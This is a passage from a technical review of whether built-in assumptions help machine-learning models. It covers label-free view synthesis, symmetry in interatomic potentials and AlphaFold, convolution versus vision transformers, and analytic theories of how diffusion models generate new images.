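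RayZer lost more in a comparable check. When Jiang and colleagues placed the requested camera between two input cameras by averaging their inferred poses, RayZer's score on Objaverse dropped from 31.52 to 27.01. The averaging may have caused part of that loss, since RayZer's poses don't line up exactly with real ones.

Both models also keep some geometry that people supplied. UP-LVSM's seven numbers are a position and a rotation, and a fixed formula turns them into lines of sight. When Wang and colleagues replaced this part with the less constrained pose estimator from RUST, an earlier label-free model, the score fell from 28.82 to 20.92. RayZer's score on its most varied video collection fell from 24.36 to 22.73 when Jiang and colleagues gave the network poses without converting them to lines of sight. It fell further, to 20.56, when they shuffled the video frames during training. Frame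 order gives the model substantial information about the camera, even without pose labels, because neighbouring frames come from nearby positions.

### Carrying a camera movement into another scene

A model can score well on the target picture even if the description it infers isn't a camera pose. If several input frames surround the target, the description could instead encode how to blend them, such as "halfway between the second frame and the third". That description would work for that video but wouldn't transfer to another.

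*True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable* (Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann, 2025) tests whether the poses a model infers are real camera poses. The test takes the poses inferred from one video and uses them to draw new views of a different scene. A separate network, VGGT, then estimates how the camera moved in the original video and in the new views. If the inferred poses are real, the two movements match. Mitchel and colleagues ran the test on 4,000 pairs of videos from each of four collections. They used their own versions of RayZer and RUST because neither team had released code, and the RayZer team confirmed that their version of its model was faithful.

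Both models failed, even though RayZer redraws frames well within one video. Mitchel and colleagues' model, XFactor, scored more than five times as high on a measure that combines errors in the camera's rotation and direction of travel. They wanted to avoid built-in geometry, citing Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" about relying on human knowledge. XFactor represents pose as a list of 256 numbers with no assigned meaning.

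Two features of XFactor's training make those numbers transfer. The model first learns from one input picture and one target, so it cannot predict the target by blending several inputs. Mitchel and colleagues also hide complementary halves of the pictures. The part that infers the pose usually receives one half of each picture, and the part that draws must produce the other half of the target. The two halves share a camera movement but almost no pixels, so passing on pixels helps little. The training task still includes a human-supplied bias, the idea that camera movement is independent of the scene.

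Mitchel and colleagues then varied one choice at a time in the two-picture version. The scores below are for RealEstate10K, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the last column, they trained a small readout network to recover the true camera pose from the model's description.

| Version | Transfer to another scene | Readout of the true pose |
|---|---|---|
| XFactor | 47.2 | 54.8 |
| Ordinary training, without hidden halves | 36.8 | 49.8 |
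| Ordinary training, with poses forced to be a position and rotation | 35.7 | 50.6 |
| XFactor with one extra input picture throughout | 7.2 | 47.4 |

An extra input picture nearly destroyed transfer but hardly affected the readout. The model still held the information about the camera, but the part that draws the image no longer used it in a way that transferred. The same could be true of the depth map that a readout recovered from the earlier geometry-free transformer. Forcing the camera description into the form of a real camera pose made transfer slightly worse here, and much worse on a collection with more varied camera movements (26.4 against 39.4). RayZer was designed with the expectation that this constraint would separate the camera from the scene.

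Mitchel and colleagues did not test UP-LVSM. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that works across scenes, which suggests that the model's seven numbers mean roughly the same thing in every scene. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the formula, so the numbers it produced before fine-tuning might have transferred less well.

### Three-dimensional knowledge from labels

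*LagerNVS* (Szymanowicz, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against removing as much 3D knowledge as possible. Like LVSM, its model draws views with a general-purpose transformer, without building an explicit 3D scene. Unlike in LVSM, the part that processes the input photographs starts with the weights of VGGT, which had already learned to predict camera poses and depth maps from examples with 3D labels. Szymanowicz and colleagues then trained the whole model to draw new views. On RealEstate10K, it scored 31.39, compared with 29.67 for LVSM, with the same batch size and number of training steps.

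LagerNVS also has a different architecture, closer to SVSM's, so the 1.7 dB can't all be due to VGGT. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, Szymanowicz and colleagues trained the same design from three sets of weights on a mix of 13 datasets, with less training than the full model, and tested it on varied real scenes. It scored 21.02 dB starting from VGGT's weights, 18.17 dB from DINOv2's, and 18.03 dB from random weights. DINOv2's general image features therefore added only 0.14 dB, while VGGT's 3D training halved the squared error. DINOv2 had also been trained for a long time, so long earlier training alone is unlikely to explain VGGT's advantage.

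Szymanowicz and colleagues' result does not contradict Wang and colleagues' curves outright, because the curves measure how fast models improve with more data, while Szymanowicz and colleagues compared different starting weights at a single amount of data. With more training, a model that starts from random weights might catch up. But the full LagerNVS also outperforms LVSM on the dataset where Wang and colleagues saw benefits from relying less on three-dimensional assumptions, so catching up would take more data or computation than LVSM had.

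The knowledge from VGGT is human-supplied in the sense that people chose the 3D labels, but it reached LagerNVS only through weights that further training could change. When Szymanowicz and colleagues froze those weights, the score fell from 21.02 to 19.01, and the pictures lost reflections and fine texture. VGGT had learned to predict shapes, and colour and shine are mostly a distraction in that task. With enough pictures from a world with different geometry, training could in principle overwrite what VGGT had learned, but it could not change the formula in NeRF.

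AnySplat combines VGGT's learned features with a hard constraint, an explicit scene made of 3D Gaussians. Given two photographs without poses, it scored 17.05 on RealEstate10K, while LagerNVS scored 25.54. Much of that gap must come from something other than the Gaussians, because two other systems that use them scored about 24 on the same test. But AnySplat's design does cause one kind of error. Each Gaussian must lie on the line of sight of a pixel in an input photograph, so AnySplat leaves holes in areas that no photograph shows. LagerNVS can fill simple gaps, such as a hidden stretch of floor. Other systems avoid the holes by letting Gaussians sit anywhere, so the holes come from tying Gaussians to pixels rather than from using an explicit scene.

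## Removing built-in symmetry from models of molecules and images

An explicit 3D scene only approximates what a camera records, but for molecules, designers can build in an assumption that is exactly true. A molecule in empty space has the same energy whichever way it faces, so requiring a network to predict the same energy for every orientation doesn't rule out any correct predictions.

Removing this assumption could have three results. The network might do worse only when examples are scarce, which would mean the assumption had reduced the amount of data needed. It might need more computation to reach the same accuracy even with unlimited examples, which would mean the assumption still helps at scale. Or it might do better, which could happen even with a true assumption if enforcing it slows computation or makes training harder. An assumption that is only approximately true, such as locality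 in images, can also reduce accuracy directly.

### Building rotation in or teaching it

An interatomic potential is a model that takes the type and position of every atom in a structure and predicts the structure's energy and the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give these accurately but slowly, so researchers train neural networks on their results. When a molecule rotates, the predicted energy should stay the same and the predicted forces should rotate with it.

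The simplest equivariant networks guarantee this with a formula such as

Fᵢ = Σⱼ w(dᵢⱼ) (rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here Fᵢ is the force on atom i, rᵢ − rⱼ is the arrow from atom j to atom i, and w is a learned function of the distance dᵢⱼ between them. Turning the molecule changes no distance, so every w stays the same while every arrow turns. The sum therefore turns with the molecule, whatever function w training produces. Richer equivariant networks also use angles, or more detailed descriptions of how neighbours surround an atom, and combine them only in ways that ensure the predicted forces still turn with the molecule.

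An unconstrained network works on raw coordinates and has no such guarantee. Engineers can teach it the symmetry through data augmentation, in which they rotate each training molecule at random, keep its energy label and rotate its force labels to match. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many versions of a structure would cover each symmetry, assuming that energies change noticeably over about 0.1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre).

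| Symmetry | Versions of each structure |
|---|---|
| Mirror inversion | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifting a repeating cell 10 Å wide | About 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

The figure for rotation counts only the directions in which an atom 4 Å away can lie. Including rotations about each direction would raise it to about five million. Networks need far fewer copies in practice, because they interpolate between orientations and because large datasets contain similar groups of atoms facing many ways. Covering every reordering of the atoms is infeasible, so even models that their designers call unconstrained nearly always have that symmetry built in. Adding random copies also reduces the last errors slowly. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number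 of copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies.

### Saving data and saving computation

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant transformer of similar design on a simulated task with a known, exact symmetry. Three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and each network takes their surfaces at two moments as input and predicts them at the next. The direction of gravity is also an input, so rotating the whole scene, including gravity, rotates the correct prediction in the same way. Both networks treated the pieces of surface as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole, so the comparison isolated the effect of building in symmetry under rotation, reflection and shifts of position.

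With practically unlimited data, the lowest squared error L that each network could reach with C arithmetic operations was

L = 1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer

L = 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant transformer

Brehmer and colleagues tested budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and the equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's throughout. The standard transformer needs about 13 times the computation to halve its error. The exponents in the formulas for the two networks' error agree within their uncertainty, so the results fit a permanent advantage as well as a shrinking one. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8 over the tested range and disappears near 10²⁷ operations.

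Counting operations overstates the equivariant network's efficiency, because its many small steps make poor use of graphics processors. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same operation count could differ up to tenfold in training time. Most of the thirteenfold advantage could therefore disappear when measured in training time, until someone writes faster code.

The equivariant network's saving in data was easier to match without built-in symmetry. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, its lead over the standard transformer grew substantially as the number of distinct examples fell. Training the standard transformer on randomly transformed copies of the examples closed that gap, provided it made thousands of passes through the data. When every example was new, using transformed copies made no difference, and the equivariant network was still ahead.

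### Whether the advantage grows with scale

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, ran a similar comparison on real chemistry, using 34 million structures from the Open Molecules 2025 collection. They tested four networks that pass information between neighbouring atoms, and fitted the curve F / C^γ to each network's error, where C is the amount of computation. A larger γ means that error falls faster as computation increases.

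| Network | Rotation | γ | Drop in error from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Not built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in, using arrows between atoms | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in, using finer directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, the advantage of the equivariant networks widens with scale, and they conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the model to discover. Their figures support a narrower conclusion. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation, yet their exponents differ far more from one another than EGNN's does from the basic network's. Most of that spread must therefore come from something else, most likely the richer geometric features of GemNet-OC and eSEN. The exponent of eSEN also rose when they gave it finer directional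 features. Such features are still a human-supplied bias, but they add more than rotational symmetry alone.

Augmenting the data with rotated copies did not close this gap. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the basic network for 100 passes over 1 per cent of the data, it overfitted without rotated copies. With them, its exponent returned to about 0.14, as if the copies were new data, but eSEN's lead kept growing. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry, which required five rotated copies of each example, multiplied the computation by six and left the exponent unchanged.

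Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because they found them too unstable to scale up on this task. This is a large omission, since their basic network may poorly represent the best unconstrained designs.

### Molecular models without the constraint

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with a billion weights and nearly the same architecture as the language model Llama 2. It receives raw coordinates and no list of which atoms are neighbours. They compared it with a small version of eSEN trained on the same four million structures with about the same amount of computation (roughly 10²⁰ operations). The test molecules had compositions absent from training. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

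| | Transformer | Small eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Average energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Average force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer's energy error is 9 per cent lower, but its force error is 41 per cent higher, and most simulations depend mainly on forces. It is also faster, despite having more than 160 times as many weights, because current chips and software suit its large, uniform operations. A true constraint can therefore reduce performance because the operations that enforce it run slowly, even though the symmetry itself does no harm.

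Kreiman and colleagues tested how well the transformer had learned rotational symmetry. They rotated the forces it predicted for a molecule and compared them with the forces it predicted for the rotated molecule. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was above 0.99. For a single force vector, 0.99 corresponds to an error of about eight degrees, so the symmetry was close but not exact. The training schedule had about 70 passes through the data, far fewer than the 20,000 orientations in Bigi and colleagues' estimate.

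The title somewhat overstates what the experiment showed. Kreiman and colleagues supplied rotational symmetry by training on randomly rotated examples, and their final model treats atoms as an unordered set and sums one energy per atom. But they did not supply a rule for how interactions weaken with distance. In the model's early layers, attention between atoms falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do. In later layers, it falls roughly as the inverse of the distance, as electrostatic energies do.

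A resemblance like this could be a coincidence, so Kreiman and colleagues replaced the real energies with a sum of 1/r^α over all pairs of atoms, where r is the distance between the atoms and α was set to 1, 2 or 4, and trained new models. The rate at which attention fell with distance closely followed α (R² = 0.98), and approached the true value as data and model size grew. This is good evidence of learned structure, because the same design picked up whichever rule was in the data. However, the test favours transformers, since attention itself combines contributions from pairs.

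Bigi and colleagues' unconstrained model, PET, has more chemistry built in. It considers only atoms within a certain distance of each other, but its design does not enforce rotational symmetry. On SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules and peptides, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. For pairs of amino acids, PET's force error was 1.55 meV/Å and eSEN's was 2.00, while for water eSEN did better, with 2.50 against 3.05. PET made three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was similar. On a standard test of finding stable crystals, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925.

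These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that unconstrained models fall further behind as they grow. Unconstrained networks vary widely in quality, and how they learn the symmetry also matters. In *Improving Molecular Modeling with Geometric GNNs* (2024), a network without built-in symmetry, even with up to 26 layers, failed to match a version that first put each structure into a standard orientation. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a transformer to respect the symmetry without constraining its architecture. They report results 40 to 60 per cent better than with plain augmentation, and comparable to those of leading equivariant models.

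### Where a small asymmetry matters

A model with a low average error can still break a symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores models on how exactly they respect rotation. Most models with the symmetry built in score 1.000, while PET and other unconstrained models score close to zero. PET predicts forces so well that its low score must reflect a strict scale rather than a failure to learn rotation.

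Scale doesn't guarantee that a model will learn even an easy symmetry. Some of the tested models have rotational symmetry built in but must learn mirror inversion from the data, where adding one inverted copy of each structure would cover it. A few of these models learned it to the limit of the computer's precision, but others built the same way failed to learn it.

For titanium, the remaining error changes the predicted structure. In titanium's body-centred cubic structure, the forces on each atom cancel by symmetry. With an equivariant model, a crystal that starts in this structure stays there, even though the structure is unstable at low temperature. PET's tiny asymmetries push the crystal into a different, more stable structure. That may help someone searching for stable materials, but it would mislead someone studying the original crystal.

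Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax 256,963 crystal structures. Afterwards, 70 per cent still had their original symmetry within a tolerance of 0.01 Å, and 88 per cent within 0.1 Å. Users can reduce the problem by averaging the model's predictions over many rotations. PET's scores on the crystal benchmark include this averaging, though it significantly changed only one of the measures. Designers can therefore leave a symmetry out of training and put much of it back afterwards. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) also report better stability and accuracy after adding a minimum of built-in structure to unconstrained models.

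Energy conservation is another exact law that takes extra time to enforce. Each force must equal the negative slope of the energy, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ, and computing that slope takes two to three times as long as predicting the force directly. Bigi and colleagues first trained their large materials model with direct forces, then imposed the law in a second stage. This saves computation and often improves accuracy. The law still matters in the finished model, because direct-force models with equally good test errors often did worse in practical calculations, such as those of crystal vibrations.

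### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

The best-known system to drop a built-in symmetry is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced its second version. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

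| Part | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the atoms | A position and orientation for each amino acid, plus angles for its side chain | Raw coordinates for every atom |
| Rotations and shifts | Built into the part that places atoms | Taught with randomly turned and shifted examples |
| Chemically impossible shapes | Penalties during training | No such penalties |
| Comparison with related sequences | A main part of the network | Four small blocks |
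| Table of relations between pairs of building blocks | 48 blocks of processing | 48 blocks, largely unchanged |

AlphaFold 3 places atoms by diffusion, a method that starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. Diffusion replaced AlphaFold 2's system of orientations and side-chain angles defined for amino acids, largely for practical reasons. That system is awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules, and the team had found that removing most of it from AlphaFold 2 had "only a modest effect" on accuracy.

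The new system is more accurate than its predecessor on single proteins, on complexes of proteins and especially on antibodies bound to their targets. These improvements are statistically significant (p = 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ for antibodies, and far smaller for the others), but p-values don't measure their size. The gains also can't be attributed to dropping the symmetry, because the method of placing atoms, the training data and much of the network changed at the same time. The remark about a modest effect is better evidence of what the symmetry contributed, and it suggests that the geometric machinery helped a little.

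AlphaFold 3 may also have learned some of that geometry from its training data. Diffusion models tend to generate ordered structure in parts of a protein that have none. To prevent this, Abramson and colleagues added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2, to the training set, so AlphaFold 3 learned partly from the output of a system with the old constraints.

AlphaFold 3 also makes errors that chemists can rule out in advance. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the model receives a reference structure with the correct one. In a test on small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4 per cent of its predictions still had the wrong handedness, even though the procedure for choosing among its predictions penalised such mistakes.

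### Convolution and image recognition

The assumptions behind convolution are only roughly true of photographs. Distant parts of a picture can be related, as a shadow is to the object that casts it, and position carries information, since the sky is usually at the top. Convolution is therefore likely to help when data are scarce and hurt performance when they are plentiful.

Early results matched that expectation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a transformer to patches of an image. After training on a very large set of labelled images, it needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids that put a convolutional network in front of a transformer did slightly better with small amounts of computation, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

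Later work traced much of the gap to the age of the ResNet design. The modernised convolutional network in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks for between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's specialised chips, and found that error fell steadily as computation grew. After further training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, their best network classified 90.4 per cent of pictures correctly, about the same as published vision transformers trained with comparable computation. Smith and colleagues relied on published results instead of retraining the transformers, so they could have missed a small difference. But a two- to fourfold advantage in computation, like the one in 2020, should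 have been visible.

Convolution therefore did not noticeably limit recognition at these budgets, even though its assumptions are inexact. This may be partly because stacking layers loosens the constraint.

None of these comparisons includes a plain multilayer network, whose fully connected layers would each need billions of weights for images of ordinary size. A vision transformer avoids this by applying the same weights to every patch. It drops convolution's locality between patches but keeps much of its weight sharing. Its success is evidence that a network can learn which parts of an image belong together, but not that shared weights are unnecessary.

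## Predicting an image generator's new pictures from its built-in constraints

Comparing networks with and without convolution shows whether locality and equivariance help, but not how much of a trained network's behaviour they explain. Researchers can test this more directly in some image generators that are diffusion models, like the part of AlphaFold 3 that places atoms. They work out which picture the constraints imply for a given starting point, then compare it with the picture the trained network produces.

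### Why a perfect learner would only copy

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding noise to the training pictures, from a faint grain to complete static, and adjusting a network to recover each clean picture from its noisy version. To generate a picture, a program starts with pure noise and uses the network to estimate the clean picture. It moves the noisy picture slightly towards that estimate, lowers the noise level and repeats.

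Each move depends on the score, which points in the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable fastest. Mathematically, it is the gradient of log p(x), where p is the probability density of noisy pictures at the current noise level. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and D(x) is the best estimate of the clean picture behind a noisy picture x, then

score = (D(x) − x) / σ²

A network that learns to remove noise has therefore also learned the score.

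Training penalises squared error, so the best estimate is the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind x, weighted by their probability. The only clean pictures in training are the training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on, which gives

D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between pixels. This formula can only copy. Suppose there are two training pictures, one all black (every pixel is −1) and one all white (every pixel is 1). The formula then gives every pixel the same estimate, tanh(T/σ²), where T is the total of all the noisy pixel values. If T is 1 and σ is 2, the estimate is 0.24, a light grey. Once σ has fallen to 0.5, the same total gives 0.999, which is almost pure white. Each move towards white also raises the total, so the process ends at the white training picture.

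With thousands of training pictures, the nearest one likewise takes almost all the weight as the noise falls. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) conclude that anything original in a diffusion model's output must come from the model's failure to reach the optimum of its training objective. They looked for a failure that would produce sensible new pictures.

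### The best local and equivariant estimate

Kamb and Ganguli took the two assumptions behind convolution and derived the best estimate that obeys them. Under locality, the estimate for a pixel can depend only on a square patch around it. The formula has the same form, except that it compares patches instead of whole pictures and gives each pixel its own set of weights. One corner of the picture can therefore end up matching one training picture while the opposite corner matches another.

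Equivariance has the same effect as adding every shifted copy of every picture to the training set. On its own, it lets the model produce only those shifted copies. Combined with locality, it lets a patch anywhere in the new picture match a patch from anywhere in a training picture. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the generation process converges, each pixel of the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the area around that pixel. They call the result a patch mosaic.

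The black and white pictures show how much novelty this allows. With three by three pixel patches, the estimate for each pixel is tanh(T₉/σ²), where T₉ is the total over the nine pixels of its patch. A finished picture can be any black and white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Horizontal stripes qualify if each is at least two pixels wide, since at least six of the nine pixels in each patch then match the centre pixel. On a 32 by 32 pixel grid whose edges wrap around, such stripes alone give about 4.9 million possible pictures from a training set of two.

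Real convolutional networks usually surround the picture with zeros, which gives them information about where the edges are. Kamb and Ganguli allowed for this by matching edge patches only with training patches at the same distance from the same edge, and corner patches only with those from the same corner.

### Comparing the formula with trained networks

They tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, an eight-layer ResNet, in which each output pixel can depend on an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels, and a U-Net, which shrinks the picture and then enlarges it again, so that each output pixel can depend on the whole picture. They trained both on four collections of small pictures: MNIST's digits, FashionMNIST's clothes, CIFAR-10's varied photographs and CelebA's faces. They gave the formula and each network the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the finished pictures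 pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r², alongside the copying formula's score.

| Training pictures | ResNet, theory | ResNet, copying | U-Net, theory | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The ResNet figures, from 0.94 to 0.96, are high for a formula that involves no training of its own. But pictures of clothes are so alike that the copying formula already scores 0.80 against the U-Net, which makes 0.93 less impressive there than 0.95 is on CIFAR-10. The theory also used 20 steps to generate each picture, while the networks used 150. When the networks also used 20, the ResNet medians were between 0.90 and 0.94, and nobody has explained the difference.

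The theory has one adjustable quantity, the patch width, which it can't predict. At each noise level, Kamb and Ganguli chose the width that made the theory best match the trained network's estimates on separate samples. The best width starts large and shrinks to three pixels by the last steps. The prediction therefore needs a trained network, but only to supply a short list of widths.

The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes on FashionMNIST, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. In the later steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so nothing coordinates the number of sleeves on opposite sides of the picture. Locality lets the model combine patches in new ways, but it also limits how well the parts fit together.

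Changing the design had the effect the theory predicted. When Kamb and Ganguli let the edges of the MNIST pictures wrap around, which removes information about position, both the formula and the ResNet produced textures instead of recognisable digits. The median r² dropped to 0.77, still well above the 0.15 for copying.

On CelebA, however, the U-Net departed from equivariance. A version of the theory that assumes only locality, in which patches match only training patches at the same position, scored 0.90, against 0.85 for the full version, which also assumes equivariance. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every CelebA picture, and the U-Net can infer position because its receptive field covers the whole picture. The ResNet's receptive field is smaller, and the full version predicted its less orderly faces better than the locality-only version did. Training apparently overrode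 equivariance where the architecture allowed it and position was useful for modeling the data.

Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which break the theory's assumption of locality. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions had a median r² of 0.77, against 0.48 for copying. In the largest group of examples, the network seemed to turn the formula's jumble of patches into a coherent object, often by smoothing the background around it. Local patches therefore still predict much of the layout, but they don't explain what makes the object recognisable.

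Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, independently reached a similar theory that doesn't use equivariance. They found that different trained networks depart from the copying formula in similar ways, and that, except at the highest noise levels, averages over patches describe the networks' estimates better than the formula does. If networks with different designs depart from the formula in similar ways, the cause could be something other than their design.

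### Locality from the training pictures

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from the data. A network that learned how similar nearby pixels are would rely mostly on those pixels, even if its design allowed it to use the whole picture.

Their argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best estimate of the clean picture that uses only weighted sums of the noisy pixels. The filter breaks the picture down into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary independently of one another across the training set. If a pattern has variance λ² in the training set and the noise has variance σ², the filter multiplies the pattern's strength by

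λ² / (λ² + σ²)

and adds the patterns back together. Strong patterns pass through almost unchanged, while the filter suppresses those weaker than the noise.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show how this produces locality. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The pixels can brighten together, a pattern with a variance of 1.9, or one can brighten while the other darkens, a pattern with a variance of 0.1. When the noise variance is 1, the filter keeps 66 per cent of the first pattern and 9 per cent of the second, so it estimates each pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and 0.04. The area that the estimate draws on therefore shrinks as the noise weakens, until it is little more than the pixel itself. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this shrinking in trained networks,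 but here it follows from the correlation alone.

Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how strongly a network's estimate for one pixel responds to a change in each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar sensitivity maps, and both resembled the Wiener filter's, even though the transformer's design doesn't force it to be local. On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of centred faces, the U-Net's map for a pixel near one eye had a complicated shape that followed correlations across the face and differed from the map for a pixel at the centre.

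These comparisons were made by eye, and the maps depend on what researchers measure. A diffusion model can output either the clean picture or the noise, and a simple formula converts one into the other. But when the noise is strong, the best estimate of the noise at a pixel is close to the pixel's own value minus a constant. A map for the noise therefore looks extremely local, even if the same network's estimate of the clean picture depends on a wide area.

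Their most telling experiment altered the data. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net from scratch. All the pixels of the W now varied together, including those far apart. At low noise levels, a W appeared in the new network's map. By the Wiener formula, the network should respond to the W with strength

γ²n / (γ²n + 3σ²)

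where γ is the largest change that the W makes to a pixel and n is the number of pixels it covers. If γ is 0.1 and n is 100, for example, the strength is one half when σ is about 0.58, and 0.97 when σ is 0.1. A pattern too faint to notice in any one pixel can still have a large effect, because so many pixels carry it. The U-Net's convolutions had left it free to learn a dependence that was not local at all.

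### Scoring the rival predictions

Lukoianov and colleagues also built their own predictor. It replaces Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with masks, one for each pixel, that keep only the pixels the Wiener filter weights heavily enough. It is not equivariant, and they found that equivariance did not improve the results. They compared its pictures with those of a trained U-Net without attention, using 128 noise samples per dataset. The table gives the average R².

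| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying formula | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's theory | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Masks from the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, trained from different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The masks do best of the four formulas on every dataset. The Wiener filter beats Kamb and Ganguli's theory on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but roughly ties with it on faces, although the paper's introduction describes the filter as better than all earlier methods of that kind. The masks need adjustment too, because someone has to choose a threshold for how much weight is enough. Lukoianov and colleagues used a lower threshold for MNIST than for photographs and faces. With the higher threshold, the masks would have scored about 0.42 on MNIST, less than the plain filter.

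Kamb and Ganguli's theory scored 0.90 for a U-Net on CIFAR-10 in their own test and 0.30 in this one. The two teams used different U-Nets and different numbers of steps, and one reported medians while the other reported averages. Kamb and Ganguli also label their scores as correlations. If these are squared correlations, they ignore differences in overall brightness and contrast, so they can't be lower than R² and may be much higher. Implementation also matters, as the same theory scored only 0.28 on MNIST in the first version of the paper by Lukoianov and colleagues. The ranking within one table is therefore more informative than any comparison between the two papers.

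The last row compares two U-Nets that started from different random weights. Given the same noise, they produced nearly the same digits, with an R² of 0.97, while the best formula reached 0.49. The two networks must share a good deal that neither theory includes.

### Changing the network and keeping the pictures

In May 2026, Levine and Weiss replied to both sides in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started each variant from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version with a fourth shrinking stage, which widens the area each output pixel depends on, mostly copied training pictures. A version with only two stages produced badly distorted faces.

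These results fit Kamb and Ganguli's account, in which a wider view leads to copying, but two other variants are harder to explain that way. Reducing the number of channels (the values the network computes at each position) made the faces blurry, although each output pixel still depended on the same area. A plain fully connected network, which has no locality, copied the 1,000 training pictures when its hidden layers had 1,000 units. With 500 or 100 units it produced new pictures, losing more detail as the layers shrank. Limiting a network's capacity can therefore prevent copying, as limiting its field of view can.

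Levine and Weiss also prove that a network computing only weighted sums must generate a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same average and correlations as its training pictures. Two training sets that share those statistics therefore lead to identical outputs. To check this, they trained such a network on faces, used it to generate a new training set, and trained a second network on that set. The two networks produced almost the same pictures from the same noise.

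This also limits what we can conclude from the Wiener filter's good scores. The filter is a network of this kind, so it can represent two distinct types of picture, such as shoes and shirts, only by blending them. It can still score well because R² depends mostly on getting the large light and dark areas right. Networks that can compute powers of the pixel values use more of the data's statistics. If a network can compute cubes, the logarithm of the probability density is a polynomial of degree four, which in one dimension allows two peaks but not three.

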